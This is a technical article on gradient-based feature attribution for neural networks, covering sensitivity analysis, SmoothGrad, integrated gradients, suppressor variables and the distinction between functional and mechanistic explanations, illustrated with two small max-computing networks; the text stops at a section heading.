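# Gradient-Based Feature Attribution, and Functional versus Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

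## Classifiers, gradients and two kinds of explanation

Feature attribution is a way of explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model. It scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it mattered to the output. Gradient-based methods compute these scores from derivatives of the output, which take little compute to obtain for a neural network. The methods belong to the wider field of explainable AI, or interpretability, which studies why trained models produce the outputs they do.

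Explanations are needed because a network learns its behaviour from examples and can do well on tests for the wrong reasons. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes two image-recognition models that were about equally accurate at recognising horses. Attribution revealed a difference that the accuracy figures did not. One model, a deep network, responded to the outline of the horse, while the other, an older kind of model, relied mostly on a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse photographs.

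In that case, a map of the important pixels was enough to expose the problem. Researchers disagree about whether such a map explains the model. Some accept a list of the human-readable parts of the input that contributed to a decision, while others want a description of the internal mechanism that produced it.

### From features to class scores

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each of several classes. The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), called features. In a greyscale image, each feature is the brightness of one pixel. A colour image has three features per pixel, for red, green and blue.

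A neural network computes this function in layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases. The nonlinear function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. It looks too trivial to matter, but without some nonlinearity between them any number of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. With one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) the whole network is

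f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Deeper networks nest the same pattern further.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called the logit, which can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has an example with the classes chair, television and couch. If their logits are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier outputs "chair".

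An attribution method explains one number at a time, so its user has to choose between the logit and the probability. If the television logit falls from 1 to −1 and the other logits stay the same, the probability of "chair" rises from 0.67 to 0.84. An attribution for the probability therefore mixes evidence for chairs with evidence against televisions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced the same choice when they generated artificial images to show what a network had learned about a class. They maximised the logit, because an image can also reach a high probability by suppressing the other classes. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear.

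### The gradient, and how to get it in one backward pass

The partial derivative of f with respect to a feature xᵢ, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. If it equals 5.5, then raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.055. The gradient is the list of all these partial derivatives, one per feature. It describes only small changes around one input, and the same feature may have a quite different derivative at another input.

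Backpropagation computes the gradient for every feature in one pass from the network's output back to its input. One could also estimate the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, rerunning the network and recording how much the output changes. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so this would take more than 150,000 runs.

Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through a small function that shows how. It is not a neural network, but the procedure is the same:

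y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5

The forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values. The logarithm is 0.693, the product is 10 and the sine is −0.959, so y = 0.693 + 10 + 0.959 = 11.652.

The backward pass starts at y and computes the rate at which y changes with each of its terms. The logarithm and the product are added, so each has a rate of 1, and the sine is subtracted, so its rate is −1. A change in x₁ reaches y along two paths, through the logarithm at a rate of 1/x₁ = 0.5 and through the product at a rate of x₂ = 5. The chain rule multiplies the rates along each path and adds the results, so ∂y/∂x₁ = 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. For x₂, the product contributes x₁ = 2 and the sine contributes −cos(5) = −0.284, so ∂y/∂x₂ is about 1.716. One backward pass gives both derivatives because the rates computed near the output are reused for every input.

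The backward method saves more computation as the number of inputs grows. In a timing test by Baydin and colleagues on a physics formula with 50 variables, computing the gradient by brute force took almost 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, compared with about twice as long for the backward method. Baydin and colleagues say the backward method typically takes as much computation as two to three evaluations of the function, while Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, says it often takes as much as four to five. Either way, the multiple does not grow with the number of features. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

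The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where its input is positive and 0 where its input is negative. It is undefined at zero, where Simonyan and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting it to 0. In the backward pass, each ReLU therefore lets the gradient through if the unit was active on this input and blocks it otherwise.

Most people who use backpropagation use it to train networks. They differentiate the network's error with respect to the weights, then adjust the weights to reduce the error. Gradient-based attribution keeps the trained weights fixed and differentiates a class score with respect to the input. The backward pass that computes derivatives for the weights can also compute them for the input, which largely explains why gradients became such a popular basis for explanations. Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP are the main alternative. They run the model on many altered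 copies of the input and compare the outputs, so they need no gradients or access to the model's internals.

### Interpretation and explanation in the 2017 tutorial

Montavon and colleagues began their tutorial by defining words such as "interpret", "explain" and "understand", which had no settled meanings in this field. They ask what we can learn about a network that has already been trained.

The tutorial defines an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of. The concept is typically a class, which the network represents with one output neuron, and people can't tell what a neuron stands for by looking at it. Images and texts are such domains, because people can look at or read them. The tutorial gives sequences of unknown symbols and word embeddings (the long lists of numbers that networks use to represent words) as counterexamples. One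 way to interpret the class "boat" is to search for an image that activates the boat neuron as strongly as possible and treat that image as the network's prototype of a boat.

An explanation is "the collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to one decision about one example. If a network classifies a photograph as a boat, the explanation might be a heatmap, a copy of the photograph in which colour marks the pixels that contributed most. The heatmap can be coarser and mark whole regions, or finer and separate the colour components of each pixel. For a text, the explanation can be a set of highlighted words.

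This definition requires an explanation to name only features, so a correct explanation may leave out entirely how the network got from the pixels to the decision. The definition also doesn't specify what "contributed" means. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), shows why this is hard to settle. It formally defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d importance scores. But there is only one prediction to explain and there are d unknown scores, so infinitely many lists of scores could fit it. In practice, each method selects one using its own definition of contribution, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from these different definitions.

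### Functional and mechanistic understanding

Montavon and colleagues used "understanding" to mean a functional understanding of the model, as opposed to a "lower-level mechanistic or algorithmic understanding". They aimed to characterise the model's behaviour as a black box, without trying to explain its inner workings or internal representations.

A functional explanation describes how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts produce a behaviour and how they work together. In 2017 the remark mainly told readers what the tutorial would cover. Since then mechanistic interpretability has become a research field, and its surveys now use the distinction to separate their subject from functional methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count input attribution among the methods that identify which inputs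 matter but not the computations that link inputs to outputs. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call such methods "traditional interpretability". They add that these methods generally need one forward and one backward pass, whereas a mechanistic study may have to train additional models or test a network's components one after another.

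The distinction is less sharp than these definitions suggest. A gradient calculation runs through every layer of the network, so it uses the internals even though the resulting heatmap does not describe them. The explanation is still functional, because that depends on what it describes and not on how it was computed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the split between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading", because studying behaviour is part of how scientists find mechanisms.

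The two camps also use the word "feature" differently, which causes a lot of confusion. In attribution research, a feature is a coordinate of the input. Barez and colleagues use the word for a structure in a network's activations (the numbers its units produce while it processes an input) that both correlates with some concept and influences what the model does. Their simplest example is a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changes its value. Here the word "blue" in the text is an input feature, and the neuron is an internal feature. From here on, "feature" alone means an input feature.

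### Two networks that compute the same function

Two very small networks illustrate the difference between the two kinds of explanation. Both take two non-negative numbers and return the larger one. Each has a single output and no softmax, so the output can be treated as a logit.

Network A comes from the 2017 tutorial:

A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(0.5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + 0.5 ReLU(x₁ + x₂))

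Network B does the same job with two hidden units:

B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

For the input (3, 2), the three inner units of A have the values 1, 0 and 5. Halving these values and adding them gives 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3, which the outer ReLU leaves unchanged. The two units of B have the values 1 and 2, which also add up to 3.

The agreement holds for every pair of non-negative inputs. In A, the first two units together give the distance between the two numbers, whichever is larger, and the third gives their sum; half the sum plus half the distance is always the larger number. B starts from x₂ and adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds it, if it does. So A treats its inputs alike and B does not. When the inputs trade places, the two networks still agree, but different units do the work:

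| Input | Larger number | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 0.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| (2, 3) | 3 | 0 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The last row shows why the inputs must not be negative. At (−1, −2), neither network returns the larger number, and their outputs no longer match. Barez and colleagues warn that two large models can likewise behave identically on every test but compute their answers in very different ways, and that the difference may appear only on kinds of input that nobody tested.

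On non-negative inputs, "it returns the larger number" is a complete functional description of both networks, but a mechanistic description has to distinguish them. Whether an attribution method should also distinguish them is less obvious, because it scores the inputs but may use the hidden units to calculate those scores. Later sections compare each method's results for A and B at the input (3, 2).

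## Scoring features by the squared gradient

Sensitivity analysis is the simplest way to turn a gradient into an attribution. Its user picks one output of the network, usually the logit of the predicted class, differentiates it with respect to every feature at the given input, and squares each derivative. The sensitivity score of feature xᵢ is

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

A high score means that a small change in the feature would move the output a lot, up or down. Simonyan and colleagues motivated the use of gradients with a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ is an obvious measure of how much feature i matters. Near any given image, a linear function approximates a deep network, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the network's output.

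Adding up the scores gives

R₁ + … + R_d = ‖∇f(x)‖²

which is the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how steep the function is at x. The scores therefore divide up the local variation of the output and leave its value unexplained. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the more basic question is what makes it a car at all.

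Networks A and B, the two small networks that return the larger of two numbers, show the gap. At (3, 2), the first and third inner units of A are active. They contribute (0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) to the gradient, which sum to (1, 0). The two units of B contribute (1, −1) and (0, 1), which also sum to (1, 0). Squaring does not change these values, so both networks get the scores (1, 0). The scores add up to 1 although the output is 3, and they would still be (1, 0) at (300, 2). The second number scores zero because a small change to it does not change the output.

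A derivative depends only on the values of the function near the input, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. This property, called implementation invariance, can fail where the function has a kink. At (3, 3), for example, the maximum has no derivative, and the usual convention for ReLUs (a derivative of 0 at zero) gives scores of (0.25, 0.25) for A and (0, 1) for B.

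### Signed, absolute and squared gradients

Montavon and colleagues list medical diagnosis, ecological modelling and the prediction of mutagenicity (whether a chemical causes mutations) among the earlier scientific uses of sensitivity analysis. The mutagenicity study, *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), differentiates the class probability instead of a logit and keeps the sign of each derivative.

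Their model was a Gaussian process classifier, which is a probabilistic model rather than a neural network. Its features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew that ten of these make a compound mutagenic and that five counteract the effect. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 by their average derivative over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. A substructure called an epoxide usually makes a compound mutagenic, but chemists had documented in the 1980s that it does not do so in steroids. The derivatives reflected this exception and were just below zero for almost all steroids with an epoxide.

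Squaring would have hidden the main result, because harmful and protective substructures would both have received positive scores. The sign is less useful for photographs. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative of the logit, and for a colour pixel they kept the largest of its three values. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests why the absolute value works better for everyday images. The derivatives for a ball are negative if it is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one, though both are evidence for a ball. The sign is informative for the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which are always white.

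Ranking features by their squared derivatives gives the same order as ranking them by absolute value, but squaring exaggerates the differences. If two features have derivatives of 3 and 1, the first has 75% of the total by absolute value and 90% after squaring. Wang and colleagues note that Gevrey and colleagues proposed using both the gradients and their squares.

Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether their maps located objects. They treated the highest-scoring pixels as samples of the object and the lowest-scoring as samples of the background, used colour to separate the object from the background, and drew a box around the object. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this method had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This was a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without boxes. So gradients contain information about where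 an object is, which is a weaker claim than saying they explain the classification.

### Saturation

Consider a network with one feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so the output is 1 and the derivative is 0. Sensitivity analysis therefore gives x, the only feature, a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

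Baehrens and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When a point lies in the middle of a cluster, the probability of its class can be at a maximum, where all first derivatives are zero. They proposed using second derivatives, which show the direction in which the probability falls fastest. This works at a peak but, as they acknowledged, not where the probability is flat. At x = 2 in the example, every higher derivative is also zero.

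The score of zero correctly reflects that small changes to x have no effect at x = 2. But most users want to know how much the feature contributed to the output being 1 instead of 0, which requires a comparison with another input. Integrated gradients makes this comparison by adding up the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the input.

### Noise in deep networks

Gradient maps for large image networks look speckled, with some bright pixels on the object and many others seemingly scattered at random. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the explanation that the scatter comes from abrupt changes in the gradient, though they considered that the network might really depend on those scattered pixels. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border to the next. If the pieces are small, the derivative at one exact image depends partly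 on which piece the image happens to fall in.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how this depends on depth. They built networks with one input number and 200 ReLUs per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, and a plot of the derivatives resembled a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

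Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2ᴸ after L layers. The gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, but only a quarter are active for both inputs. Each layer therefore halves the fraction of one input's active paths that are also active for the other. After 24 layers the correlation is about one in 17 million. It falls far more slowly in residual networks, where shortcut connections carry a layer's input past the layer. They predict a correlation of 0.7 for a 100-layer residual network with suitable scaling.

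All of this concerns untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training, so their theorem can't by itself explain speckled maps from trained networks. Smilkov and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a trained network. They moved a photograph in tiny steps towards a slightly noisy copy that looks the same to a person. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely.

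Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

Each ε is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little further visible difference. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging the gradients around a point to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

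The average gradient is the gradient of a blurred version of f, so SmoothGrad explains a slightly different function from the one the network computes. For networks A and B at (3, 2) with σ = 0.5, the first number stays larger in about 92% of noisy copies, and the average gradient is about (0.92, 0.08). The second number now gets some credit because it is larger in the other 8%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wants to know about the exact input or about nearby inputs.

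A much larger σ would also give some copies of (3, 2) negative numbers, for which A and B no longer return the maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) makes the equivalent criticism for images, that SmoothGrad samples pixel values outside the valid range. This adds noise of its own, in a proportion of up to 12.6% in one experiment. The evidence in SmoothGrad's favour is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients, but they had no correct maps to compare them with.

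### Which output to differentiate

The logit seems a sensible output to explain, because it concerns one class at a time. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a flaw in that choice. With z₁, z₂, … for the logits, the softmax probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every input, because exp(zᵢ + g) = exp(g) × exp(zᵢ) and the factor exp(g) cancels between the numerator and the denominator. However, the gradient of each logit changes from ∇zᵢ to ∇zᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any differentiable function. If g is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel, that pixel will dominate the map for every class.

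Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19, an image network. They added a multiple of the activations in the top left corner of a late layer to every logit, then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to score regions of an image. The heatmaps for the logits moved to the top left corner whatever the picture showed, while those for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added term, since it has no effect on the training error.

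If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that they so often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by treating the logits as a model of the images themselves. Suppose that the joint probability density of an image x and class i is exp(zᵢ(x)) divided by a constant. Dividing by the total over all classes gives back the softmax, so the assumption fits any classifier. If the classes are equally common, then

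log p(x | class i) = zᵢ(x) + constant

and the gradient of the logit is the gradient of this log density. On this reading, a logit gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class, and that isn't the same as what separates the class from others. Adding g to every logit alters the implied density and leaves the classification alone. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradient maps look sensible when the implied density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

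To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. They trained one in the standard way, one with score matching, which pulls the implied density towards the data, one with the effect of score matching reversed, and one with a penalty on large gradients. They checked the implied densities by generating images from each network and testing whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

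| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Next they replaced the pixels with the lowest gradient scores by the average pixel value and measured how much accuracy remained. The networks with score matching and with the gradient penalty kept the most accuracy, and the one with reversed score matching kept the least. In a further test, the gradients of the two best networks identified the standard network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network's logit gradient mainly carries information about that network.

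The experiments fit the hypothesis, but smoothness alone might also explain the better maps, since score matching and the gradient penalty both make the function smoother. The gradient penalty even gave the better images of the two, although it was not designed to model the data. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain this result.

An obvious reply is to differentiate the probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did. For class c the gradient is

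∇p_c = p_c × [p₁(∇z_c − ∇z₁) + p₂(∇z_c − ∇z₂) + …]

Only differences between logit gradients appear, so ∇g cancels. When the network is nearly certain of class c, p_c is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero, which is a form of saturation. With two classes, all feature scores shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. With more classes, the map mostly reflects the contrast between class c and the other classes that still have some probability. Differentiating the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but the user has to choose the class to compare against.

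Srinivas and Fleuret add that differentiating after the softmax does not make gradients reliable in general. Adding a small, rapid oscillation to the training loss, such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x), changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. Unlike the shift in the logits, this does alter the predictions, but too little to notice. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. However, Sarpong and Commey (2026) still take the logit as the output to explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods.

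### Suppressor variables

A different objection applies even to a linear model with a perfectly well-behaved gradient. Suppose that someone wants to recover a signal from two measurements:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The ideal model is f = x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so squaring gives both features a sensitivity score of 1. But x₂ is pure noise, so on its own it carries no information about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it helps a model only by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature.

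Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, taking their terms from a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. They distinguish the filter, the weights that extract the signal, from the pattern, the direction in which the data change when the signal changes. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The noise largely determines the filter. If the noise enters the measurements in different proportions, the weights have to change even though the signal enters as before. For instance, if x₂ = 0.1 × noise, the ideal model is x₁ − 10x₂ and the sensitivity scores are (1, 100). The uninformative feature now has by far the higher score, so ignoring low-scoring features would not exclude it.

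In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) regard this as a failure of attribution. They propose a minimum requirement called the statistical association property. A feature may receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target that the model should predict. Gradients violate this requirement, as do integrated gradients, LIME and most other popular methods. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and an attribution will highlight age. A doctor could easily conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model might put weight on a protected attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

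The opposing view is that the scores (1, 1) are correct, because they describe the model and the model does use x₂. Much of the disagreement comes from two different ways of changing x₂. Take a signal of 1 and noise of 4:

| Change | x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Raise the noise itself by 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Raise only the recorded value of x₂ by 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A derivative corresponds to the last row, where one feature changes and the other stays fixed. The middle row matches Haufe and colleagues' point that intervening on the suppressor in the real world does not change the output, and they question whether the model "uses" the feature. Both rows are accurate. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes the situation in causal terms. Signal and noise both influence x₁, so once x₁ is known, x₂ becomes informative about the signal. The value x₂ = 4 alone gives no information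 about the signal, but together with x₁ = 5 it determines the signal exactly.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) discusses the same choice for Shapley values, another way of defining contributions, and concludes that it depends on the application. Its examples of credit scoring and biological discovery call for different answers. The same seems true for gradients. An engineer who wants to know what will happen if the sensor for x₂ fails needs the score of 1, because the model will break. That score would mislead a biologist looking for causes of a disease, even though it is correct as a functional explanation of the model.

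Haufe and colleagues accept that most methods aim to find the features a model uses, but they argue that people rarely want only that. Checking a model for bias or making a scientific discovery requires knowing why the model uses a feature, which no gradient can show. Keeping the gradient's sign does not help, because a feature that is real evidence against the target could also have a gradient of −1. The information has to come from the data. Kindermans and colleagues estimate the pattern from how each feature varies with the output, which in the example gives x₂ a value of zero. They extend the procedure neuron by neuron to deep networks.

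### Whether large gradients mark informative pixels

The objections so far rest largely on small examples and theory. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested on real image datasets whether pixels with large gradients matter more for classification than pixels with small ones. They trained a network and ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients. They then made two new datasets, one keeping only the top-ranked share of the pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked share, with the other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and compared the accuracies. If larger gradients indicate more informative pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

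For a simple network trained on photographs of house numbers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful than those with the smallest. On images of clothing, the gradient ranking was generally no better than a random one. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered on purpose to cause mistakes, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful on all four datasets.

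A weakness of this test is that the fresh networks may rely on cues that the original network ignored. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same meaningless pattern. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction. Even so, the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

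Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The gradient highlights the meaningless block because the digit appears there in other images. When they always put the digit at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of this result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the simplest case, an image has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and the other nine are zero. The theorem describes an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large for all of the first five numbers and zero for the last five.

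The function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ behaves this way. It classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the five numbers, wherever the signal is. This gradient is accurate, because raising any of the five would raise the output. But four of them are zero in any given image and contribute nothing to the sum. The leakage here is the difference between sensitivity and contribution from the car example, and it need not mean that the gradient misrepresents the function. A heatmap of sensitivity scores can still highlight places that could have contained evidence but are empty in that image.

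Shah and colleagues concentrated on plain gradients, which pass the randomization tests that several more elaborate methods fail. More recent work suggests that the problem extends to attribution methods more broadly. *Feature salience* (2026), which does not repeat Shah and colleagues' experiments, reports that attributions depend mainly on structural properties of an image unrelated to what the model learned about the classes. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which methods favoured visually striking parts of an image even when those parts had been absent during training.

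## Dividing the output among the features

Contributions, unlike sensitivity scores, divide up the output. In a linear model, the contribution of a feature is its weight times its value. For f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ at (4, 0), the output is 8 and the contributions are 8 and 0. The sensitivity scores are 4 and 25, so they rank the second feature far above the first, although it adds nothing to the output.

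A deep network has no single set of weights for its features, because its gradient changes from one input to another. A method for computing contributions must therefore specify which gradient to use and what starting value to measure each feature from.

### Taylor decomposition and gradient times input

Montavon and colleagues begin with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and derivatives at one chosen point. They choose a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero, and expand the function around it:

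f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + remainder

The first term is zero by the choice of x̃. Each term of the sum belongs to one feature and serves as its contribution:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The remainder is not attributed to any feature, and it can be large. The saturated function from the previous section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a root at 0, where its derivative is 1. For the input 2, the formula gives a contribution of 1 × (2 − 0) = 2, twice the actual output of 1.

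The result also depends on the root point, and a function may have many. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2 equals 3 at (3, 2). With the root point (2, 0) the contributions are (1, 2), and with (0, 2) they are (3, 0). Both pairs add up to 3, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

Both difficulties disappear for ReLU networks without biases. If someone doubles the input of such a network, every weighted sum in the first layer doubles, and so does the output of every ReLU. The doubling carries through all the layers, and the same argument works for any other factor t ≥ 0:

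f(tx) = t × f(x)

Scaling the input never changes the sign of a sum, so the same units stay active all the way along the line from the origin to x. The function is therefore linear along this line and its gradient is constant. Montavon and colleagues place the root point on the line, as close to the origin as they like. The output there approaches zero, the remainder vanishes, and xᵢ − x̃ᵢ approaches xᵢ. What is left is the formula known as gradient times input:

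Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Networks A and B have no biases. At (3, 2), both have the gradient (1, 0), so both get the contributions (3, 0), which add up to the output of 3. At (300, 2), the contributions rise to (300, 0) and the output rises to 300.

A feature now gets a high score only if it is present in the input and the model's output changes with it. This removes the feature leakage in the example with five possible signal positions, because multiplying by the input leaves a score only at the position that contains the signal.

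Most real networks, however, have biases, so the scores need not add up to the output. For x₁ + x₂ − 2 at (3, 2), gradient times input gives (3, 2), which adds up to 5 instead of 3. Saturation is also still a problem, since the score for the saturated function is 0 at x = 2.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) replaces the gradient at one point with the average gradient over many points on the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The baseline is a reference input meant to contain no signal, such as a black image. The point a fraction α of the way along the line is x′ + α(x − x′).

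A small further step dα moves feature i by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα. This changes the output by that distance times the partial derivative at the current point. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the integrated gradient of the feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In words, the contribution is the distance the feature moves times its average derivative on the way.

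For the saturated function with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the rise in the output from 0 to 1, while the Taylor decomposition gave 2 and gradient times input gave 0.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over evenly spaced points. For the saturated function, ten points give a contribution of 0.8 and a hundred give 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each point requires one gradient calculation, so integrated gradients takes at least 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

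Users can check whether they have used enough points, because the exact contributions must satisfy

IG₁ + … + IG_d = f(x) − f(x′)

The features' contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It holds because, in each small step from x′ to x, the changes due to the separate features add up to the change in the output. If the computed contributions have a different sum, the calculation needs more points. Completeness also means that the scores have the same unit as the output. In a model that sets insurance premiums in dollars, a contribution of 40 accounts for 40 dollars of the difference from the baseline premium.

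Like the gradient, integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because its formula depends only on the function the network computes. With the baseline (0, 0), networks A and B both get the attributions (3, 0) at the input (3, 2). Gradient times input gives the same result, as it does for any bias-free ReLU network with a baseline of zeros, because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. Layer-wise methods such as DeepLIFT can violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw, because training can reach the same function with different weights, and they argue that these accidental differences should not affect an explanation.

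Both guarantees need a condition that the original paper left out. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that Lerma and Lucas had shown the original paper's completeness statement to be false in general. The statement assumed only that the function is differentiable almost everywhere, which still allows it to be non-differentiable at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. This happens on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3) for the function that returns the larger of two numbers, because it has a kink wherever the two are equal. With the usual convention for a ReLU's gradient at zero, the computed attributions are (1.5, 1.5) for network A and (0, 3) for network B. An exact tie along the whole line is unlikely for a real image, so the missing condition probably matters more for the theory than in practice.

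### The link to cost sharing

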